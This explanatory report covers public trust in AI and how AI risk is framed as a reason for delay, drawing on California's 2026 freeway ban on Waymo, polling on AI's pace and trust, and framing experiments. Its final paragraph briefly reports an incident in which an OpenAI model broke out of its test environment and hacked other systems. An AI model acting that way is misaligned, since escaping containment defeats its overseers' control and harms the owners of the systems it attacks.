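# Public trust in AI and the framing of AI risk as a reason for delay

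## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a reason for delay?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally requires human judgement, such as writing, programming, reading medical scans or driving a car. Companies have spread these systems quickly since the early 2020s. Some scientists, campaigners and company heads want AI to slow down because of the harm it might do. Others answer that delay also does harm, or that the rules should wait instead. The disagreement covers chatbots, self-driving cars and the data centers that house the computers, and it often continues even when people agree completely about the facts.

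AI risk became a reason for delay on California's freeways in November 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of them. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. On November 5 three of its cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction. A day later another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson's statement that Waymo's freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone episode had involved no injuries or collisions. In September the company had published a crash analysis covering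 271 million miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and it called the data "unequivocal".

Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) immediately follows that claim in its headline with the words "imminent hazard", and both statements can be true.

### One record, two frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some of its features count more than others. The DMV used a hazard frame, which emphasizes that cars drove into places full of construction workers and equipment, and kept doing so. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them the following May, after several cars entered closed sections. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more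 than a dozen such incursions. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that the cars returned later that year, starting in Phoenix. More incidents followed on Route 101 in November. The DMV's spokesperson stressed this sequence to the public broadcaster KQED, whose *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes the November incidents as following "prior restrictions and corrective actions" from the spring.

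Waymo compares its cars with the human drivers who would otherwise have been on the road. It reports 0.67 crashes per million miles in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, and estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271 million miles, the difference comes to 841 fewer crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figure upward because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment probably doesn't explain the difference, since crashes in which an airbag went off show the same 82% reduction without it. Researchers outside the company have found a similar reduction. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and puts the rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers,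 over about 50 million driverless miles.

Under the hazard frame, Waymo should stay off the freeway until it has fixed the fault, whereas the comparative frame favors keeping its cars running and adding more. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the highway safety offices of the US states, made the comparative case in July 2026, months before the ban. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, asked for "progress, not perfection" and warned against overreacting to "a single viral video". (A video of the Interstate 280 incident had already spread widely by the time the DMV's order became public.) Waymo's conduct does not fit either frame neatly. It defended its record but also took its passenger service off freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order did not apply.

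Each frame leaves out something important. The hazard frame leaves out how often the hazard occurs. In its statements to reporters, the DMV gave no rate of incursions per mile and no figure for how often human drivers enter closed lanes by mistake. It also didn't address who would drive the passengers once the Waymos were gone.

The comparative frame has a worse gap because the ban applies to freeways, and Waymo's figures for human drivers cover only surface streets. The company excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. The count would also have missed the November incidents, since a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds no crashes. An average can hide a fault that every car in the fleet shares, and three cars entering the same closure on the same day looks like that kind of fault. Waymo also concedes that it has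 not driven far enough to compare deaths. The 82% figure therefore supports the DMV's decision to leave the cars on city streets, but it is a poor reason to object to the freeway order.

Precautionary framing presents an uncertain harm as a reason to wait, restrict or stop until more is known. The DMV argued this way. The incursions had injured nobody, but the department was concerned that a car might strike a worker in the future. It didn't estimate how likely that was, and its argument led to a restriction that would apply until a condition was met. Such reasoning assumes, often without saying so, that waiting does less damage than carrying on. Comparative arguments challenge that assumption. On its website, Waymo addresses why it doesn't wait until the technology is perfect, citing modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which earlier deployment prevented more harm.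 Wrongly blocking a technology causes harm, as does wrongly allowing one, but nobody in the dispute has produced figures showing which harm would be greater for freeways.

A framing effect is, more narrowly, a change in people's stated views caused by how an issue is described. Researchers test for one by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions and comparing their answers. In the strictest version, the descriptions are logically equivalent. For example, one group might read that Waymo's cars avoid 82 of every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, and the other that they still have 18 of them. If the groups then differ on whether to allow the cars, the wording caused the difference. Most political framing is looser. "Imminent hazard" and "82% fewer" convey different facts, so a reader who changes their mind may be responding to the emphasis or to new information.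 California ran no such experiment, so the case shows which frame a regulator used but not whether it changed anyone's views.

### What has to wait

A demand to slow AI down can refer to at least four things.

- Training a model, the stage at which a company runs a learning program over large amounts of data to produce a new system. The people behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause had this stage in mind, and the pacing proposals of 2026 bear on it too. A delay here leaves every existing model in use.
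- Releasing a model or using it, which the industry calls deployment. The public waits, but the developer can go on improving the system and can use it in-house.
- Building the data centers in which companies train and run their models. If one town refuses, the effect on AI depends on whether the company finds another site or has capacity to spare, and it may take years to appear.
- Making rules. A legislature can put off a law, or a government can suspend one that it already has. Nothing in the technology slows down as a result, and developers get a longer spell without the constraint.

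California's order delayed only a small part of Waymo's deployment, passenger trips on freeways. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, so it can gather freeway experience and revise its software while passenger service there is suspended. The order didn't affect data centers, and it required no new law because the DMV changed the terms of a permit Waymo already held. The ban is therefore weak evidence that caution slows the development of self-driving software.

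People can also apply precaution to AI laws instead of to AI itself. A legislator might reason that, because the harms of AI are uncertain and a hasty law could do damage that is hard to undo, lawmakers should wait for better evidence. A related argument is that regulation is itself dangerous because it holds back growth or lets a rival country get ahead.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts with different demands. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI more capable than people could wipe humanity out, wants an international effort to halt AI development or control it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen sees the danger in stagnation and regulatory overreach, so he wants restrictions loosened. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with harm to marginalised communities today, defends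 refusing harmful systems even when engineers could build them. This last demand is for refusal rather than delay, because no later date would satisfy it. The comparison shows how differently a risk can translate into policy, but it covers only one text per camp, so it can't show how many people in each camp would support that text's demands.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle came into AI policy from environmental law, and it has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, governments may act to prevent a serious harm before scientists have proved that it will happen, and uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The best-known wording of this form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the strong form, whoever wants to use a technology must first show that it is safe.

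People who invoke weak precaution tell regulators not to wait for proof, while people who invoke strong precaution tell developers that they must wait for it. Weak precaution also leaves the choice of measure open. California could have required a specialist in every car on the freeway, made Waymo route its cars around known construction sites, or just demanded more data, and any of these would have satisfied the principle as well as a ban did. This flexibility is a large part of why so many people can accept weak precaution, and why accepting it does so little to settle what regulators should do.

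The DMV's order uses both forms. The department needed only the weak form to act before anyone was injured. The condition for lifting the order is closer to the strong form. The restriction stays until "Waymo demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", as quoted by the Associated Press, and the department has set no timetable. But California had at first let Waymo carry passengers on freeways, and it shifted the burden of proof only after the same failure had come back. The required proof is also fairly specific. Waymo has to show that its cars can cope with construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated road conditions.

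Strong precaution is hard to apply because "safe" can mean different things. If it means no crashes, human drivers already fail the standard. GHSA puts deaths on American roads at more than 36,000 a year, and Adkins complained that people "quietly" accept this record while expecting automated cars to be flawless. If "safe" means safer than the average human driver, Waymo has met the standard for injuries on city streets, but it has not yet driven enough miles to meet it for deaths or on freeways. A believer in strong precaution who accepted this comparative standard could agree with Adkins about city streets and with the DMV about freeways. Much of the apparent disagreement over precaution is about where to set the safety threshold.

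### Trust in the car, the company and the regulator

Most people cannot check these claims themselves, so much depends on whom they believe. "Trust in AI" combines at least three separate judgements.

To trust a system is to expect it to do its job under given conditions. People can reasonably have high trust in a Waymo on a city street and low trust in the same car near a freeway work zone.

Trusting a company means expecting it to report honestly, repair faults and stop when it should. Waymo's record gives reasons both to trust and to distrust it. The company publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, though no rule requires it to. Its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. But Waymo also returned to the freeways after a repair that did not hold, and Potter reported that it described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" when the DMV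 saw a pattern.

Trust in the government is the expectation that officials will notice a problem and act on it. The DMV acted within a week of the Route 101 incursion. The public has less to rely on at the federal level. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but warned that the available crash data are too poor for anyone to constantly monitor a much bigger fleet.

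A person can hold any of these kinds of trust without the others. Someone may think that the cars drive well but still want their expansion to wait, because they think federal officials would be slow to notice if a new version, or a competitor's fleet, drove worse. Someone else may have doubts about the cars but accept them because the DMV has shown that it will restrict a permit. An argument for delay can therefore succeed by lowering people's confidence in regulators, even if their opinion of the cars stays the same. Another hundred million miles of crash statistics from Waymo would do little to ease that kind of doubt.

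## How much do people trust AI, and do they want it slowed?

Most Americans lack confidence in AI companies and in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. It also reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

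Over the course of that five-point rise, Democrats overtook Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government on AI. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Much of the apparent opinion about AI regulation probably reflects how people feel about whoever runs the government.

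Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust to handle AI. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more, a gap smaller than the poll's 2.9-point margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither.

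Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell in 2026 but remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31% in 2025. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

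### Using AI without trusting it

AI use has grown even though trust in it is low. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured both use and trust in a phone poll of 1,397 adults conducted March 19 to 23. Fifty-one percent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, almost unchanged from a year earlier, while 76% trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. At least 27% of adults must therefore have used AI for research despite this low trust, and they make up more than half of those who used it that way.

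People can distrust a chatbot and still use it for jobs where a mistake matters little or where they can check the answer. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the full list of questions and answers from the February survey, shows that 61% of chatbot users say the tools help their productivity and 9% say they hurt it.

Many of the people who trust AI least don't use it. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. These figures can't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Among the non-users in Pew's survey, the most common major reason for not using AI was a lack of interest, at 60%, while 54% cited worries about their personal information and 45% cited doubts about accuracy.

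NORC and Quinnipiac may have found nearly the same opinion, even though half of NORC's respondents trusted AI information and only 21% of Quinnipiac's did. NORC counts the 45% who had "some trust" as trusting, while Quinnipiac counts the 49% who could trust AI "only some of the time" as distrustful. In February, the online pollster YouGov (2026) used a different scale and found that 35% trust AI a fair amount or a great deal. In that poll, 63% of respondents had used AI.

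### Most people say AI is moving too fast

In the AP-NORC poll of September, 64% of adults said that AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story on the poll, reports that 27% thought the pace was about right. In a Pew poll in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. In two polls for *The Economist*, the share who said AI was moving too quickly was 71% on May 9 to 11 (YouGov, 2026) and 65% about three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

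The last column of the table leaves out everyone who did not choose one of the three answers about pace.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Everyone else | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
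| Labow, AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

YouGov's second result was six points lower than its first, from less than a month earlier, but among people with a view the share rose slightly. The first poll's answers add up to 100%, so it apparently had no "not sure" option. Undecided responses also explain why Pew and AP-NORC have almost identical headline figures. Pew offered "not sure" and 16% chose it, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll picked a side. Without the undecided, the two polls are ten points apart.

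These comparisons are between separate polls, so they can only suggest how the wording affected answers. YouGov also recruits differently, from its own panel of volunteers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left out such opt-in panels because they can give badly biased results. Roser compared five polls that recruit at random, and negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

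Far fewer people were positive about AI in polls that offered a middle answer. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Only 9% were more excited, while 52% were more concerned and 37% said equally both. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May, and again 9% thought AI did more good than harm, while 52% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac offered only two answers, more good or more harm, when it asked about AI in people's day-to-day lives, and 34% chose more good. Many of those people would probably have chosen a middle answer if Quinnipiac had offered one.

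Claims that concern is growing depend on the starting year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives Pew's full series for "more concerned than excited": 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and then 51%, 50% and 52%. Nearly all of the rise happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was spreading, and the level has hardly moved since. Gallup's figure for "more harm than good" rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it was 40% in 2023. Quinnipiac's equivalent rose from 44% to 55% in a year, but it has no reading from before 2025.

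Opinion worsened on some points during 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), based on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, reports more worry that AI is moving too fast. Negative expectations for the environment and for schools also rose sharply, mainly because of young adults. Overall unease may have leveled off in 2023 while the number of specific concerns grew, but this is hard to confirm because few pollsters have asked the same question for long. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

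### "Too fast" is not a vote for a ban

People who say that AI is moving too fast have not asked for a moratorium, which is a temporary ban, usually for a stated period or until a condition is met. They haven't said whether they want companies to train fewer models, release them later or build fewer data centers, and some may mainly want lawmakers to act faster. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

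Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI* has the clearest evidence that people can want AI slowed and still accept it. In March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% agreed that people urgently need to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. Perhaps they would like a slower pace but don't expect to get one. The question format may also have inflated both figures, since people tend to agree with statements pollsters give them. In the same poll, four in ten agreed that AI would create more jobs than it destroys, but when Quinnipiac offered a choice that month between fewer jobs, more jobs and little difference, 7% chose more. Ipsos also points out that 80% of Americans think the world in general is changing too fast, so some of the discontent with AI's pace may not be about AI.

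Majorities do support a pause when polls ask about one directly. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules, cites the survey in its collection of polls, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*. As Public Citizen describes it, the question presented proof of safety as the benefit of waiting and mentioned no downside.

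A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, did mention a downside of slowing AI. In that poll, which Public Citizen also lists, 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. Support is higher than for the pause, but the proposal is much milder because companies could keep developing AI under safety rules. Slower development is also an odd downside to name when most respondents already think development is too fast. A harder test would be to name something people would miss, such as an earlier cancer drug or a tool they use at work.

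Two other questions come a little closer to such a test. In 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters to choose between a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But that option also promised to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so the answers are weak evidence of how far behind China people would let the US fall. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, includes an international survey that Ipsos ran for Google. Worldwide, 58% put advances in science, medicine and other fields ahead of protecting industries through regulation, and 41% chose protection. Regulation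 no longer had majority support when people had to weigh it against a concrete benefit, though the survey did not ask about a pause, and protecting industries is a weaker motive than preventing disasters.

When polls offer the option, many people choose to accept AI with conditions rather than refuse it. Quinnipiac asked people what they would prefer if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) similarly found in Pew's June survey that people were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely wanted a human to review its work, even though 60% were uncomfortable with its use for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment. A hospital with enough staff to do the reviewing could meet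 that demand without delaying AI.

### Trust in other countries

Americans are unusually doubtful that their government will regulate AI responsibly. The AI Index cites an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The US came last at 31%, just behind Japan at 32% and Hungary at 33%, while trust was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia.

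The American figure depends on how the question is worded. When Pew asked in spring 2025 whether people trusted the US to regulate AI *effectively*, 44% trusted it and 47% distrusted it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, which asked about degrees of confidence, only 25% had "some" or more. The US is clearly among the less trusting countries, but its last-place ranking is based on one question and a gap of one point.

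People in countries with high trust in government also tend to be more hopeful about AI. In the Ipsos data, people in Southeast Asia are among the most optimistic, while those in North America and Europe are generally more nervous than excited. Some of this difference may come from the samples. Stanford HAI warns that another online survey, by the University of Melbourne, overrepresented younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and the Ipsos survey may have done the same.

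Worldwide, 59% of respondents in 2025 thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous, so some people must hold both views. According to Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, excitement and nervousness are now nearly level and increasingly occur in the same people. Attitudes have otherwise changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, the same timing as in Pew's American series.

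### Who worries, and about what

Young Americans use AI the most and have some of the most pessimistic expectations of it. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's polling, the share of under-30s who said AI does "more harm than good" rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The evidence is mixed on whether young people are more concerned about AI's pace. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, but a later YouGov poll found that 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

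Democrats worry more than Republicans, by 22 points on AP-NORC's pace question in September but only 5 in YouGov's poll at the end of May. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, which may have swayed some Republicans, but the change of pollster could also explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the worry well. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%). People rated their own knowledge, but the results give little support to the idea that familiarity alone would calm the public.

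Jobs are the most consistent worry. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. People are less worried about their own jobs. In March, 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Worries about privacy are nearly as common as those about US jobs overall, with 71% in Pew's February survey expecting AI to make their personal information less secure.

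A similar share of people say they are concerned about human extinction when a pollster brings it up. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair, but "could potentially" sets a low bar, and a person may be concerned about something they think very unlikely. Each of these questions also covers only one harm, so the percentages measure how many people share a worry, not which worry they would name first. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press, but said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks.

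Without prompting, people mostly think of something more ordinary. When Pew asked in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots. Smaller shares named robots or science fiction (8%), expressed negative views of AI (4%) or mentioned work or jobs (1%). Less than half a percent named driverless cars, despite the argument over Waymo.

It is harder to tell how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. Awareness has grown: 48% of adults had heard a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in December 2022. Yet 47% told Quinnipiac in March that it affected their daily lives only a little or not at all. By October data centers had become prominent in some midterm races, according to the Associated Press, but that could reflect concern about electricity bills as much as about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important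 for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said so about protecting workers, and slightly under half about competing with China. These answers compare goals within AI policy, so they don't show whether AI would influence people's votes more than an issue such as grocery prices.

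## How far does framing change what people fear and support?

After the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models, two pollsters asked Americans about the pause. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, YouGov found 58% to 61% in favor, depending on the wording, while the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of "more than 1,000". That change may have lowered support by up to ten points, or the two pollsters may have reached different people.

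### How a framing experiment works

An experiment can tell those explanations apart. A researcher randomly assigns people to read a particular text or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something neutral. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions of AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

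FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three such experiments, with 7,867 US adults, on how best to explain bias in AI systems. The treated groups had to keep a short message on the screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, while the control group went straight to the questions. The researchers checked that random assignment had spread the main demographic groups evenly.

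Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in a control group support a pause, and that 450 of 1,000 people who read a warning about AI do. The effect is 45% minus 40%, or 5 percentage points. Another 2,000 people would have given a slightly different answer, so researchers also calculate a standard error, which measures how far chance tends to move the result:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

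The 95% interval is the estimated effect of 5 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (about 4.3 points), or roughly 0.7 to 9.3 points. The warning probably raised support, but the true effect could be almost nothing or large enough to swing a close vote. With 250 people in each group, the interval would be twice as wide and would include zero. The 5 points are also a net figure, so the warning might, for example, have won over 80 people in every 1,000 and put off 30.

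*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, before and after they heard about the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey had no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the message from the effect of attending the event. The audience had also chosen to attend, and some may have given the answers they thought the hosts wanted.

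An apparent effect can also be due to chance. If a team makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no message works, it should still expect about one false positive. Many researchers therefore preregister their experiments by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect any data.

### Beliefs move more than policy views

A single sentence barely changes opinions of AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested two different sentences on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A control group read neither. The team combined answers about developing, funding and banning AI into a support score from 0 to 4. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after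 the threatening one and 2.50 in the control group. The hopeful and threatening groups differed clearly from each other, but neither differed clearly from the control group.

Pictures of menacing film robots had no clear effect on their own. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw those pictures with the threatening sentence and highest (2.70) among people who saw images of Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one.

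Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, American researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 adults to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles were a little over 400 words long and covered health care, jobs, public safety and schools. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points, while the benefits article raised it by 0.24.

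The team also asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, which is close to asking about delay. The risk article raised agreement by 0.31 points. Agreeing means supporting strong precaution about deployment, but someone could agree and still be content for companies to keep training new models.

Some caution is warranted with these numbers. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but did not apply this filter to the control group, so the groups they compared were no longer purely random. Their published text also gives the same two figures, 0.24 and 0.67, for a different question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

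The widest gap between beliefs and policy views comes from an experiment on energy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Some read that AI could cut energy use and emissions in buildings, and others read that putting AI into every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland does. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text worsened people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5.4. The positive text improved views of the environmental impact by 20.5 points and reduced support for the rules by 4.2, though the drop in support could be due to chance.

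Even the 5.4-point estimate is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction. A conventional two-sided interval would run from about 0 to 11 points.

The table divides each change by the length of its scale so that these results can be compared. This measure is rough, since a shift of 5% of a scale doesn't mean that 5% of people changed their minds.

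| Negative message, compared with none | Outcome | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | View of AI's environmental impact | −29.4 (−100 to 100) | 15% |
| Article on AI's risks, May 2024 | Expected effects on jobs, health care and other areas | −0.80 (1 to 7) | 13% |
| Article on AI's risks, May 2024 | Support for developing AI | −0.67 (1 to 7) | 11% |
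| Article on AI's risks, May 2024 | Understand all problems before release | +0.31 (1 to 7) | 5% |
| Article on AI's risks, May 2024 | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 (1 to 7) | 4% |
| Text on AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | Stricter environmental rules | +5.4 (−100 to 100) | 3% |
| One threatening sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | General support for AI | −0.09 (0 to 4), could be chance | 2% |

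Support for regulation probably moves so little because it is already high. Brodeur's control group, which read nothing, averaged 41.7 on the scale from −100 to 100. The 2024 benefits article did not reduce support for federal regulation either, so people can apparently become more hopeful about AI without wanting it less regulated.

Support for spending was easier to influence. Brodeur's positive text raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. But the text had just described energy savings in buildings, so it came close to arguing for the subsidy directly. Crediting the information to a scientist rather than a news report made almost no difference to any of these results.

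### Fear, hope and support for a pause

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna summarizes a University of Oxford master's dissertation that included a question about a moratorium, which neither the 2024 team nor Brodeur's asked about. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which in debates about AI usually means human extinction.) The experiment divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three groups read that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article dealt only with the dangers, the hope article stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

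The fear article raised people's estimate of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. The hope article increased it slightly more than the others, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hope article found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work.

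A campaigner who wants a pause might therefore do best with fear, while one who wants a new agency might do better by explaining how the agency would help. But one dissertation is limited evidence for this. With about 300 people in each group, the estimated effect on a yes-or-no question that about 40% answer yes would have a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The experiment also used only one article for each emotion, and the articles may have differed in other ways. Johanna concludes that fear itself drove support for the pause, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the difference between groups, because participants were randomly assigned articles, not feelings. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, a program that supports work on humanity's long-term future, provided the funding.

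### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

A frightening message can be a poor way to get people to act. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Participants picked the most and least compelling message from each of 15 sets of four. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

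This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, so they can't rate everything as important. It ranks the messages and measures their relative strength. But the test had no control group, so it can't show whether the extinction messages worked better or worse than no message at all. Johanna's fear article could raise support for a pause and still do worse than a message about jobs in a direct comparison. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone went on to sign a petition.

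Trippenbach and Scala wanted a particular kind of result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to make the public demand safeguards on AI. Their paper argues at length against extinction messages before describing the test, partly on the theory that people push away reminders of death. The ranking is consistent with that theory, but people might also have rated extinction lower because they found it implausible.

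A more recent test supports the explanation based on plausibility. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people used a dial to record their reactions while listening to a script. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants now found catastrophe plausible, and many were horrified.

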